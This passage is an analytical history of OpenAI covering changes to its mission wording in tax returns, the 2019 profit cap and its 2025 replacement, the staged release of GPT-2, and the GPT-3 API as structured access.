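The achievements OpenAI listed in the same returns changed similarly. For 2016 it listed a software toolkit, about five research papers and a conference that participants organized themselves. For 2020 it added an API that approved developers could use to build on GPT-3. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 lists free public access to its language models through ChatGPT, and more than $15 million in grants and API credits for nonprofits and researchers. By then the benefits OpenAI shared were mostly free or subsidized use of its products.

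### The single sentence of the 2024 return

In its tax return for 2024, OpenAI replaced its whole mission statement with one sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity. Press coverage focused mostly on the removal of "safely", a word that had appeared only in the returns for 2022 and 2023, though all the earlier ones mentioned "safe AI technology". *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) linked the deletion to the company's restructuring, but wrongly stated that "safely" had appeared in every earlier return. It also lists six versions of the statement, which makes five changes, not the six in its title.

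The new sentence is the mission from the 2018 Charter, which OpenAI first put in a tax return on November 17, 2025, twenty days after the restructuring. In a statement quoted by Gioino, OpenAI said that it had only reworded its mission, and that it still meant to pursue it mainly by trying to build safe AGI and "share the benefits with the world". OpenAI (2019) had already used the same formula in *OpenAI LP*, the announcement of its for-profit company. The timing is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI stopped caring about safety in 2025. In the same return, OpenAI still described its goal as "safe, effective, and productive" AI.

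The wording still matters for accountability. Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who noticed the change, compared the two versions in The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* and argues that it will be hard to hold the boards to account for safety when neither the nonprofit's mission nor the company's mentions it. The same objection applies to distribution. OpenAI kept the first half of its 2019 formula and left out the second half, which covered both building safe AGI and sharing the benefits. It also removed "as widely and evenly distributed as possible", which had been in all eight earlier returns. "Evenly" was vague, but an outsider could have pointed to an uneven result, whereas "benefits all of humanity" gives an outsider very little to measure.

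The phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" disappeared at the same time. OpenAI had used it in its 2016 application for tax exemption, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, and kept it in its tax returns through 2023. By then the nonprofit had controlled a company with paying customers and outside investors for several years.

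### The 2019 profit cap

For most of this period, the only promise to share the benefits that involved a number was OpenAI's limit on profits. In March 2019 OpenAI moved most of its staff into a new company, OpenAI LP, because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing and talent. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, and anything above it would go to the original nonprofit, whose board also controlled what OpenAI called a "capped-profit" company.

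OpenAI negotiated the limit on returns separately with each investor. For the first round it was 100 times the money invested, and OpenAI expected later rounds to have lower limits. Investors would keep returns up to their limit, and the nonprofit would receive the rest. On the day of the announcement, TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, which would reach the limit at $1 billion.

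| Total return on $10 million | Investor keeps | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $200 million | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $1.5 billion | $1 billion | $500 million |
| $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion |

An investor could make twenty or fifty times their money, an excellent return for any startup, and the nonprofit would still get nothing from that stake. Above the cap, the nonprofit would get every further dollar. The cap was in effect insurance against a future in which AGI made OpenAI so valuable that ordinary shareholders would own a large part of the world's wealth. It resembled the Windfall Clause, which also takes effect only at extreme profits. In that future, the cap would also have served the Charter's aim of avoiding undue concentrations of power by limiting how rich investors could become.

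OpenAI treated this future as a real possibility, writing that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and employees. Most of the value would then belong to the nonprofit, which would not have to divide the money equally or ask the public how to spend it. TechCrunch wrote that the nonprofit would hand the money out as it saw fit. OpenAI had promised to spread its profits, but a small board would decide how.

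To protect the mission, OpenAI had investors and employees sign agreements that the company's duty to the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. Only a minority of the board could hold stakes, and only directors without them could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions on payouts. But OpenAI also wrote that it "may update our implementation as the world changes", while remaining committed to the mission "legally and personally". It had again given notice that its arrangements might change, but this time it did not say what would justify a change or rule any change out.

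OpenAI also said in the announcement that it would focus exclusively on new technology, not commercial products, and that it hoped to work out how to earn a return only after creating safe AGI. Fifteen months later, in June 2020, it began selling access to GPT-3.

### What replaced the cap in October 2025

Investors pushed OpenAI to remove its cap on their profits. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024, and Gioino reports that the money would have turned into debt unless the company restructured so that investors could own uncapped shares. On October 28, 2025, OpenAI turned the company into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation.

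According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26 percent of the new company, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. All of them own ordinary stock that rises and falls together, with no limit on gains. The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to additional stock if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The amount of additional stock grows with the price.

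The Foundation owns about a quarter of the company's stock, but it appoints every director and can replace them at any time. Gioino confuses ownership with control in describing the nonprofit as having given up 74 percent of its control. It did give up its claim to all returns above the caps. The attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions before allowing the restructuring.

### Extreme profits later or an endowment now

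Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, presented the exchange as a gain for the nonprofit. In September, he had said in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (2025) that the stake would exceed $100 billion. When the deal closed, he wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The nonprofit's accounts support this. The cap might have brought in a fortune one day, but it had not yet provided much money. According to ProPublica's figures, the nonprofit's revenue totaled less than $10 million from 2020 through 2024, and was $11,728 in 2021. At the end of 2024 it had $14.7 million in assets and one employee.

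Critics focus on the future the cap was meant for, in which OpenAI becomes exceptionally powerful. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign whose report comes from lawyers and advocates at two nonprofits, notes that the cap would have limited investors' influence in that case. It also counts the endowment as a real benefit, because the nonprofit can begin spending sooner.

In a simple model, which structure is better for the nonprofit depends on how much OpenAI turns out to be worth. Suppose the capped claims on the company total *C* dollars, the company is worth *V*, and the nonprofit's only claim under the old structure is the excess. Under the old structure, the nonprofit then receives *V* − *C* if the company is worth more than the caps, and otherwise nothing. Under the new one, its 26 percent stake is worth 0.26*V*. The old structure is better for the nonprofit only when *V* is more than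 about 1.35 times *C*. If *C* were $1 trillion, a figure chosen only for illustration, a company worth $500 billion would give the nonprofit $130 billion under the new structure and nothing under the old one. At $10 trillion, the nonprofit would get $2.6 trillion under the new structure and $9 trillion under the old one.

The model leaves out the warrant, which would narrow the gap at the top. A tenfold rise from the 2025 valuation would make the company worth roughly $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. But OpenAI describes the extra stock only as "significant", so outsiders can't calculate how much of the gap it would close. The Foundation has to wait until 2040 to receive it. The model also leaves out dilution, which reduces the Foundation's share. When OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, Not For Private Gain calculated that the Foundation's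 share would have fallen to 22.3 percent if all the stock was new. The stake's value would still have risen, to about $190 billion.

The choice between the two readings depends mainly on how likely extreme success is. The new structure is preferable if OpenAI becomes a very large but ordinary technology company, but the old one is preferable if OpenAI creates far more value than it owed its investors, as it expected to in 2019. OpenAI has not become less confident about AGI since then, so it is odd that it gave up the arrangement designed for that case. Investors insisted on removing the cap, which suggests they thought it might cost them something, though they may also have wanted ordinary, easily traded stock.

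The argument for an endowment now also depends on the Foundation spending it. In March 2026 the Foundation announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year on work such as curing diseases and helping workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain points out that this is less than 1 percent of the Foundation's assets, whereas American law requires private foundations to spend about 5 percent a year. A new organization may have good reasons to start slowly, and the Foundation had made its first full-time hires only that month. But the campaign also notes that in an August 2026 interview Altman said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he is right, almost all of the money the Foundation received to prepare for AGI will still be unspent when AGI arrives.

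## Staged release: GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI predicted in its Charter that it would publish less, and it first acted on that prediction ten months later. On February 14, 2019, it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), and said it would not release the trained model because people might misuse it. It published a much smaller version instead. Over the next nine months it released three larger ones, ending with the full model. The episode is a good test of the safety argument for secrecy because OpenAI gave its reasons, published its evidence and eventually released the full model.

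### The model and its four stages

OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word, using 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. To get text of decent quality, it used only pages that Reddit users had linked to and others had voted up. Given an opening, GPT-2 would continue it in the same style, often coherently for a page or more. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), about half the samples on familiar subjects such as Brexit were reasonable. The model did poorly on technical subjects and sometimes described fires burning under water.

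| 2019 | Size released | What else the public got | What selected outsiders got |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text | Limited use of a demo, for a few news outlets |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training text, a baseline for detecting GPT-2's output | The two larger models, for partners in AI and security |
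| August | 774 million | A technical report and a template agreement for sharing models | The two largest models, for four university groups |
| November | 1.5 billion | Code and a stronger detector | Nothing further |

Some accounts give the smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, because OpenAI miscounted at first and corrected the figures later.

In February, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy publicly again after six months. It adopted this schedule in May, when it defined staged release as "the gradual release of a family of models over time", with pauses for people to assess each model and its effects. It released the 355-million-parameter version partly because it thought many others could already train something similar. It also considered how easily each size produced coherent text, what people were doing with the models already out, and the demand for good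 uses.

The four university partners each studied a different problem. Cornell researchers tested how readily people believe disinformation written by a model. A center on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use GPT-2. A University of Oregon group looked for bias, and one at the University of Texas at Austin studied whether detectors of machine-written text still work after someone trains the model further on specialized text. In August OpenAI said it planned to release the full model within a few months, but that misuse of the 774-million-parameter version or a partner's findings could change the plan.

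### Why OpenAI thought a delay would help

OpenAI's argument, put as a series of steps, runs as follows:

1. GPT-2 can write passable text on a chosen subject very cheaply, and further training makes it easier to steer. OpenAI's example was a version trained to write Amazon reviews with a given star rating.
2. Some people would use such a model to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others, or automate abusive posts, spam and phishing.
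3. Nobody can recall published weights, whereas OpenAI could end a delay whenever it liked. OpenAI left this step unstated, but the argument needs it.
4. Other researchers could rebuild GPT-2, but only a few organizations would be able to do so at first, so withholding it would buy some time.
5. People could use the time to study these models, build defenses and become more skeptical of what they read online.
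6. Stronger models are coming, and AI laboratories need norms for publishing them before they arrive. Biotechnology and cybersecurity researchers had long debated such norms.

The sixth step does not depend on the first two, since labs might benefit from practicing on GPT-2 even if it was harmless. OpenAI seems to have recognized this. It called both its decision and its public discussion of it "an experiment", and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". But practicing on a weak model is risky, because people who hear a warning about something harmless may ignore the next one.

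### What OpenAI found

Cornell researchers provided the main evidence that GPT-2 could deceive readers. In one group they surveyed, 72 percent judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples to imitate how disinformation campaigns work, so the result depended partly on human selection. In August, OpenAI said that this and a similar result for another model had made it generally more cautious about releasing language models.

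By November the same kind of research had made it less cautious. Cornell had asked people to score the credibility of text from three sizes of the model, out of 10. OpenAI reported these results:

| Model size | Credibility score | Gain over the previous size |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 | |
| 774 million | 6.72 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 | 0.19 |

OpenAI reasoned that releasing the full model would add little harm because it was only slightly more convincing than the one already public. Policy researchers now call this added harm the marginal risk of a release. The reasoning is sound within its limits, but the baseline was a model OpenAI itself had released in August. A company that always compares a model with its own previous release can reach a dangerous one through small steps that each look harmless. The scores also measure how far readers believe a given text, whereas OpenAI's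 original worry was about producing such text in bulk. A larger model that needs fewer attempts to write a good article would make bulk production easier even if its best articles were no more convincing.

OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95 percent of the full model's output, but said this was not good enough to rely on alone. It had estimated in August that a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9 percent or more. To see why, suppose a website gets a million posts a day and a model wrote 10,000 of them. A detector that is right 95 percent of the time on both kinds of post catches 9,500 of the fakes but also flags 49,500 posts by real people, so about five in six of the posts it flags are by real people. At 99.9 percent, it catches 9,990 fakes and wrongly flags only 990 real posts.

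Researchers at the Middlebury center trained versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and each version could produce propaganda for its ideology. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing.

This lack of evidence has at least three possible explanations. GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing, the delay may have deterred misuse, or people may have misused the smaller models without anyone noticing. OpenAI admitted that it could not know of every threat, and its own detection results make the last explanation hard to rule out. The first still seems the most likely, since OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely once such models wrote more reliably and coherently.

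### Whether the delay was a publicity stunt

Many academic researchers reacted badly in February. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reports that critics called the claims of danger overblown or disingenuous, and that some suspected OpenAI of hyping a model nobody else could test. One AI publication wrote an open letter urging OpenAI to release the model.

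The charge had some merit. OpenAI had let selected news outlets try a demo while most researchers had only the small model, and the announcement ended its discussion of the risks by inviting readers to apply for jobs. But OpenAI had also said openly that it wanted to start a debate about publication norms, which would have been hard to do without attracting attention. And if it had only wanted to make its model look dangerous, it would have had little reason to publish the finding that the full version was barely more convincing than the previous one.

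Some outsiders took a more measured view. Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, wrote *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) the day after the announcement. He argued for release because that side had not yet had much thoughtful discussion, but he was not ready to say whether OpenAI should have released the model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold it. Critics had pointed out that Photoshop also makes fakes possible, but the essay argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

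OpenAI had promised on its mission page not to keep information private for private benefit, and its release of GPT-2 mostly met that standard. OpenAI gained publicity and perhaps some recruits, but it did not sell access to the model while withholding the weights, which anyone could download within nine months. The training text was an exception, since OpenAI published only part of it.

### Rebuilding GPT-2 outside OpenAI

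The more damaging objection was that withholding the model did not work. In the summer of 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modeling, built their own 1.5-billion-parameter version. They adapted the code of GROVER, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and collected web pages linked from Reddit, as OpenAI had. In their tests, the copy scored about as well as GPT-2 on most datasets. Google provided the computing, which would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices.

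In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explained why they had published their model's weights. They wrote that OpenAI's strategy depended on such models being hard to build, and that they had shown a great many interested people could build one. They also thought that large language models were the best available tool for detecting text from other models, so publishing one would help defenders.

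OpenAI had a partial answer to both points. In February it had acknowledged that others could reproduce GPT-2, and had claimed only that its strategy would limit how many organizations did so at first. That claim held up fairly well for six months. In August OpenAI said that more than five groups had told it they had replicated GPT-2, yet nobody had published a full-size model. In May it had released samples from all four model sizes, which outsiders could use to train detectors without having the model. Samples are a poor substitute for the model, though, if an attacker has trained it further on special material. OpenAI's own tests also showed that detectors improved when trained on the larger models' output, and it cited help with detection as a reason for the final release.

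Withholding the model also made work harder for honest researchers. The Brown team tried several times, without success, to contact OpenAI's researchers about details of the model and its testing. The team also published its collection of web text, which people were still downloading nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

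Connor Leahy, a student who had also tried to rebuild the full model, decided instead to keep the copy private. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* describes a long struggle with Google's software and its documentation, so the work was difficult but within a student's reach. In the June 2019 *Addendum*, Leahy explained that the copy was weaker than the original but that somebody could use it as a "shortcut" to a better one. Leahy also thought that releasing it would undermine the case for caution.

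Several organizations made similar decisions. The GROVER team held back its larger models, and Hugging Face decided not to release a large version of a chatbot it had built on GPT-2. The Israeli company AI21 Labs released its own text generator only in a version the same size as the public GPT-2. OpenAI could fairly count this as progress toward a norm, the aim of the sixth step in its argument. But the norm was voluntary, and it took only one team that disagreed with it to make the full-sized model public. By November others had released even larger models, so further delay could protect very little and was mainly a demonstration. OpenAI waited anyway, to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process".

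### Who decides when to move to the next stage

Solaiman found no standard length for the stages of a release, and judged that serious research into social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. OpenAI paused for about three months between stages. It also chose the partners and decided when they had learned enough, and no result led it to stop the release.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board", rather than the developer, choose which outsiders receive early access, because they may fear losing it if they report unflattering results. This would help testers stay independent, and a wider range of testers would find a wider range of problems. It would not have stopped the Brown students, who needed only what OpenAI had already published.

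### Whether the delay was a rehearsal

Jack Clark, who co-wrote the February announcement, later joined Anthropic, a rival AI company. Five years after the announcement, in *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) described "wild-eyed technologists" making "some very confident claims" about the future on the strength of GPT-2. He compared such forecasts to trading in financial markets, where a person may predict an event correctly but get the timing wrong. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, noted that a model in GPT-2's class by then cost around $20 to train. That price is probably for one of the smaller sizes, but it shows how briefly a delay can keep others from obtaining a particular model.

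If the concern was right but early, the delay may have been useful as practice. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, gives a different account. It explains that the company used to expect AGI to arrive in one sudden leap, for which the only way to prepare is to treat today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". It gave GPT-2 as the example. OpenAI now expected gradual progress, with each system made safe by learning from people's use of the previous one.

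Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later led policy research at OpenAI, rejected this history. According to Nolan, he wrote that "none" of the caution rested on an expectation of sudden AGI, and that the release "foreshadowed" the company's current approach because OpenAI had published the model in steps and shared lessons at each one. Brundage has a personal interest in defending the decision, but the documents from 2019 support him. They discuss fake news, spam and impersonation and call for more study of gradual improvement in such systems, but do not mention a sudden leap.

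Brundage's larger worry was that a company that remembers GPT-2 as a foolish alarm might come to demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it holds anything back. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, similarly warned against concluding that OpenAI had looked silly without understanding exactly why the decision was a mistake. This seems right. GPT-2 did little harm, but OpenAI could not have known that for certain in February 2019, and waiting a few months to find out was a small sacrifice.

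### The "misplaced worry" and iterative deployment

In April 2026, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that OpenAI had been nervous about releasing GPT-2's weights, but that "obviously in retrospect that was a misplaced worry". He said the worry had led OpenAI to discover "the strategy of iterative deployment", which he counted among the most important things it had worked out. By then OpenAI had also become less concerned about the danger behind that worry, even in much stronger models. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

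Altman's verdict seems inconsistent with his promise in the same post of "erring on the side of caution in the face of uncertainty" and relaxing limits as evidence comes in, which fairly describes what OpenAI did with GPT-2.

He is right that the two strategies are related. In both, a developer releases something limited, watches what happens and uses the results to decide what to do next. But OpenAI's staged release in 2019 covered one family of models and ended with the weights available for anyone to download. In iterative deployment, a developer releases one system after another, usually as products or through an API, and can keep all the weights private.

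Iterative deployment has safety problems of its own. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that it works best when releases are frequent and differ only slightly, but that a new OpenAI system might differ greatly from the last. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute objected that it may expose the public to harmful abilities before the developer has dealt with them. Staged release partly avoids this by letting chosen testers examine a model before everyone has it. Nolan notes that OpenAI's 2025 post did not mention that practice.

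The difference between staged release and iterative deployment matters for the promise of broad distribution because iterative deployment sets no point at which the weights become public. If the fear about GPT-2 was misplaced, one would expect OpenAI to have released the weights of its next model sooner. Instead, it kept the weights of GPT-3 in 2020 and sold access to the model. OpenAI could reasonably reply that GPT-3 was stronger and that control lets it correct mistakes. But these arguments justify keeping the weights for as long as OpenAI thinks control is useful, whereas in 2019 it had to explain every few months why it was still holding a model back.

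## Access through an API: GPT-3 in 2020

On June 11, 2020, seven months after it finished its delayed release of GPT-2's weights, OpenAI launched its first commercial product, an API. Customers could use it to send text to GPT-3, OpenAI's new language model, and receive text back. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI did not publish GPT-3's weights or set a date for doing so.

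The API also departed from a July 2019 statement, in which OpenAI (2019) wrote that the most obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus", and that it would license some of its technology instead. Eleven months later, it was offering the API as a product. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) noted the contrast with GPT-2, which OpenAI had held back for fear of misuse.

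OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for choosing an API over open-sourcing the models. The revenue would pay for its research, few outsiders could run such large models, and OpenAI could respond to misuse by cutting off access.

### Whether sales paid for the research

OpenAI wrote that selling access "helps us pay for our ongoing AI research, safety, and policy efforts". This justifies keeping the weights private only if the research costs more than donors will give, customers pay enough to matter, and they would probably stop paying if anyone could download the model.

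OpenAI did face high computing costs. In *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, Kahn (2019) reported that computing for a single project, a system that played the video game Dota 2, had cost an estimated several million dollars. Competitors like Google owned their data centers and did not pay market rates. Publishing the weights would also plausibly have hurt sales, because any cloud company could then have hosted GPT-3 and charged less, having spent nothing on training it.

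But customers did not fund GPT-3's training. According to testimony in the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, reported by GeekWire, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, and within six months the two companies had built the supercomputer on which OpenAI trained the model. Microsoft eventually committed $13 billion, and at one point it had supplied 98 percent of the capital in OpenAI's for-profit company. The revenue argument still holds in a weaker form, because investors put in money expecting customers later, and OpenAI would have had less to offer them if it had given its best model away.

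The argument's main weakness is that it would justify withholding any valuable model forever, because a laboratory whose costs keep rising can always use more money. OpenAI could have sold access for two years and then published the weights, but it did not explain why this would be insufficient.

The argument is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's earlier pledge not to keep information private for private benefit. OpenAI could answer that the benefit was mostly public, since it had capped investors' profits and the money served its mission. Brockman had told Kahn that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license its technology, and would not do so if that conflicted with the mission. OpenAI itself would decide when it did. Still, OpenAI openly listed money first among its reasons.

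### Whether outsiders could run such models

OpenAI wrote that many of its models were "very expensive to run", so hardly anyone except larger companies could benefit from the technology directly. It hoped the API would bring the technology to smaller businesses.

This was true of the largest model. GPT-3's weights take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, a common format. Just holding them would take five graphics processors, even with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

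But OpenAI also sold access to three smaller models. It did not confirm the sizes of the four, which *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) estimates at 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. If these estimates are right, two of the models were smaller than the full GPT-2, which anyone could already download and run, so the cost of running them was no reason to withhold them.

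The Black paper came from EleutherAI, which tested OpenAI's claim in practice. According to *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), the group began in July 2020, a month after the API opened, to build a public copy of GPT-3. Most early members were software engineers and hobbyists from outside academic machine learning. They organized on an open chat server, assembled 800 gigabytes of training text and borrowed computing power from companies. They published models with 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6 billion and finally, in 2022, 20 billion parameters. The last could run on two high-end gaming graphics cards.

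EleutherAI showed that people outside the large companies could build and run models of a useful size. It did not reach its original goal, because its largest model was about a ninth the size of GPT-3. Phang and colleagues admit that volunteers often lost interest and delivered work late or not at all.

BigScience, a volunteer project, matched GPT-3's size with BLOOM, which had 176 billion parameters. BLOOM came out in 2022, the year Meta shared its similarly large OPT-175B with researchers. BigScience trained BLOOM for about three and a half months on 384 graphics processors in a public supercomputer. BLOOM was multilingual, whereas OpenAI had advertised its API for "virtually any English language task".

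But BLOOM's makers largely agreed with OpenAI about the cost. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *BLOOM* that computing costs keep most researchers from developing, testing or routinely using large models. Black and colleagues similarly write that widespread access to such models requires widespread access to computing. Publishing the weights of a model like GPT-3 would have made it usable by companies, governments and a few well-equipped universities, but few others.

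The cost of running the model is a good reason to offer an API, but not to withhold the weights. OpenAI could have released the weights and still offered an API to people without the hardware to run the model. Other companies might also have hosted it for small customers, which would probably have lowered the price. Cost justifies withholding the weights only in combination with the need for revenue or the fear of misuse. When OpenAI later explained the GPT-3 decision to the NTIA, an American government agency studying open weights, it quoted those two reasons and left out the cost.

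### Whether cutting off access stops misuse

The API let OpenAI approve customers in advance and drop them later, which it could not do with published weights. OpenAI wrote that this "feels inherently safer" because it is hard to predict how people will use a model. VentureBeat quoted this reason in its coverage of the launch, so OpenAI did not add it after critics complained.

OpenAI reviewed every application built on the API before its developer could release it to the public. It asked how open-ended the application was, who would use it and how the developer would deal with misuse. It was most wary of applications that let people generate large amounts of text on any subject, and it preferred those that limited the topic or had a person check the output. It said it would end access for harassment, spam, radicalization and astroturfing (faking grassroots support for a cause).

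This is the strongest of the three reasons, because an API provider can cut off people who misuse the model and a publisher of weights cannot. But it depends on OpenAI noticing the misuse and on the person it cuts off having nowhere else to go. Outsiders can hardly judge how well OpenAI noticed misuse, because only OpenAI could see the traffic.

The second condition held for about two years. Until 2022 nobody offered a downloadable language model close to GPT-3's size. After that, a spammer banned by OpenAI could turn to GPT-NeoX-20B or BLOOM. BLOOM's license forbade some harmful uses, but its makers could not switch off a copy. As with GPT-2, control delayed misuse of models at a given level of ability but did not prevent it. However, the provider of each newer and stronger model regains the advantage for a while.

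Black and colleagues rejected this reasoning entirely. They observed that people who argue against releasing large language models want to stop others from using them but do not propose to stop using them themselves. They argued that the companies and governments that can afford to train such models are far more likely to do large-scale harm than a random individual. They have a point, since an API does not restrain the company that runs it. But an API does hinder the spammers and swindlers OpenAI had been worried about, and Black and colleagues did not address that benefit.

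### How structured access works

OpenAI's arrangement became the standard example of structured access. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) defines the term as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, designed to prevent harmful use and to stop users from getting around the controls by modifying or copying the system. Shevlane says OpenAI had commercial as well as safety motives.

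The idea behind API access rests on a distinction between information and tools. A model's weights are a file that people can copy and study, but on the right computer they are also a tool for producing text. An API lets people use the tool without giving them the file. Shevlane compares it to a keycard that opens some rooms of a building.

Shevlane argues that a developer cannot get the same result by publishing only part of a model. Microsoft researchers tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot that sometimes produced offensive text. They withheld the last piece of code needed to generate text, but users found substitutes online. People who know enough to use a model can use it however they like, and the rest cannot use it at all. For this reason, Shevlane does not count the staged release of GPT-2 as structured access.

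A provider that keeps the model on its own computers has several powers over its users:

| Power | With the GPT-3 API |
|---|---|
| Monitor | OpenAI could see the text that applications sent to the model |
| Refuse | It allowed some uses, such as extracting keywords, banned others, such as spam, and judged sensitive ones case by case |
| Price and ration | It could set fees and limit the number of requests |
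| Change | It could alter its rules or replace the models |
| Withdraw | It could cut off a customer or remove an ability that proved harmful |

A company can use all of these for safety or for its own advantage, and outsiders may find it hard to tell which. Shevlane reports, for instance, that OpenAI did not want customers to build open-ended chatbots on GPT-3. In November 2022 OpenAI launched its own, ChatGPT. It may have had good grounds to think ChatGPT was safer, but a customer who disagreed with the earlier rule had no one outside OpenAI to appeal to.

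Shevlane considers the objection that structured access concentrates power in developers' hands, and gives two replies. First, governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. Second, publishing a model spreads power less than people assume, because each user gains the freedom to use the model but no say in how others use it. Shevlane also notes that some AI tools mainly help those who already have power; an employee, for example, cannot simply start using a surveillance system on the boss.

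The second reply fairly corrects the hopes of 2015 and is consistent with Bostrom's earlier point that openness favors whoever has the hardware, but it does not show that the API distributed power better. The first reply describes a possible future, but in 2020 no outside body set the rules for GPT-3, and OpenAI both sold access and decided who could have it.

### A university lab in 2020

The difference between weights and an API is clearest for a researcher. Suppose a small university group in late 2020 wants to find out why language models tend to assume that nurses are women. It could study GPT-2 or GPT-3.

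GPT-2's weights take up about three gigabytes and fit on one ordinary graphics card. The group can record the model's internal values as it processes the word "nurse", change some of them, and see whether the next word changes from "she" to "he". This lets the group test explanations of the bias instead of just measuring it. Through the API, the group can send GPT-3 thousands of sentences about nurses and count the pronouns, but it cannot record or change the model's internal values.

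The group might next train the model further on text that describes nurses of both sexes, to see whether the bias shrinks. With GPT-2, it can use any text without asking permission, including offensive text for comparison, and it can share the resulting model. OpenAI's launch announcement said that API customers could train on their own examples, but more than a year later Shevlane described fine-tuning of GPT-3 as something OpenAI still planned. Any training of GPT-3 would run on OpenAI's computers under its rules, and the group could not download the new model.

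Another group that wants to check the result years later can run the same experiment on the same model if the first group used GPT-2 and saved its code and settings. If the first group used GPT-3, the second needs OpenAI to grant it access and to have kept the old model running. OpenAI wrote at launch that it was "constantly upgrading our technology so that our users stay up to date". That suits a business customer, but it can make a published experiment impossible to repeat, because outsiders cannot rerun it once the provider retires the model.

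OpenAI would also have to admit the group to its academic program. In September 2020, the program had tens of thousands of applicants and had admitted very few. OpenAI was giving priority to research on fairness and representation, which might have helped this group, but a group studying, say, how models memorize their training text would have had a weaker case. Cost was another obstacle. Black and colleagues tested their own model both with and without worked examples in the prompt, but tested GPT-3 only without them because they could not afford more. For one set of tests, they had to reuse scores that other researchers had published.

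GPT-3 did offer the group abilities to study that GPT-2 lacked. Some abilities appear only in large models, as Black and colleagues stress in their case for releasing one, so even full access to GPT-2 would not reveal them. The API was the only way for most academics to study a model of GPT-3's size.

As a compromise, Shevlane suggests that researchers could send the developer a tool for analyzing the model, which the developer would run privately before returning the results. Approved researchers might also get deeper access if they promised secrecy. Either arrangement would have helped with the first experiment, but OpenAI offered neither in its announcement.

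### What Microsoft bought

Microsoft's interest in OpenAI came largely from its rivalry with Google. According to the trial testimony, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, asked the company's board in June 2019 to approve the $1 billion investment. Scott warned in their memo that Google had used its own computing systems to pull ahead in AI. Microsoft wanted a customer whose demands would show it what to build on Azure, its cloud service.

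With the investment, Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for selling technology short of AGI. OpenAI would therefore spend some of the money on Microsoft's computing services.

In a March 2018 email, Scott wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans, since he could not imagine that they had funded an open effort in order to build "a closed, for-profit thing on its back". He testified that he had only been asking whether OpenAI was entitled to pursue those plans. He also said that the donor he had in mind was his friend Reid Hoffman, who turned out to be investing in the for-profit company. The email is still good evidence of how OpenAI looked to a well-informed outsider at the time. Microsoft's chief scientist had told Scott that OpenAI had "been sharing their work openly, per their basic tenet".

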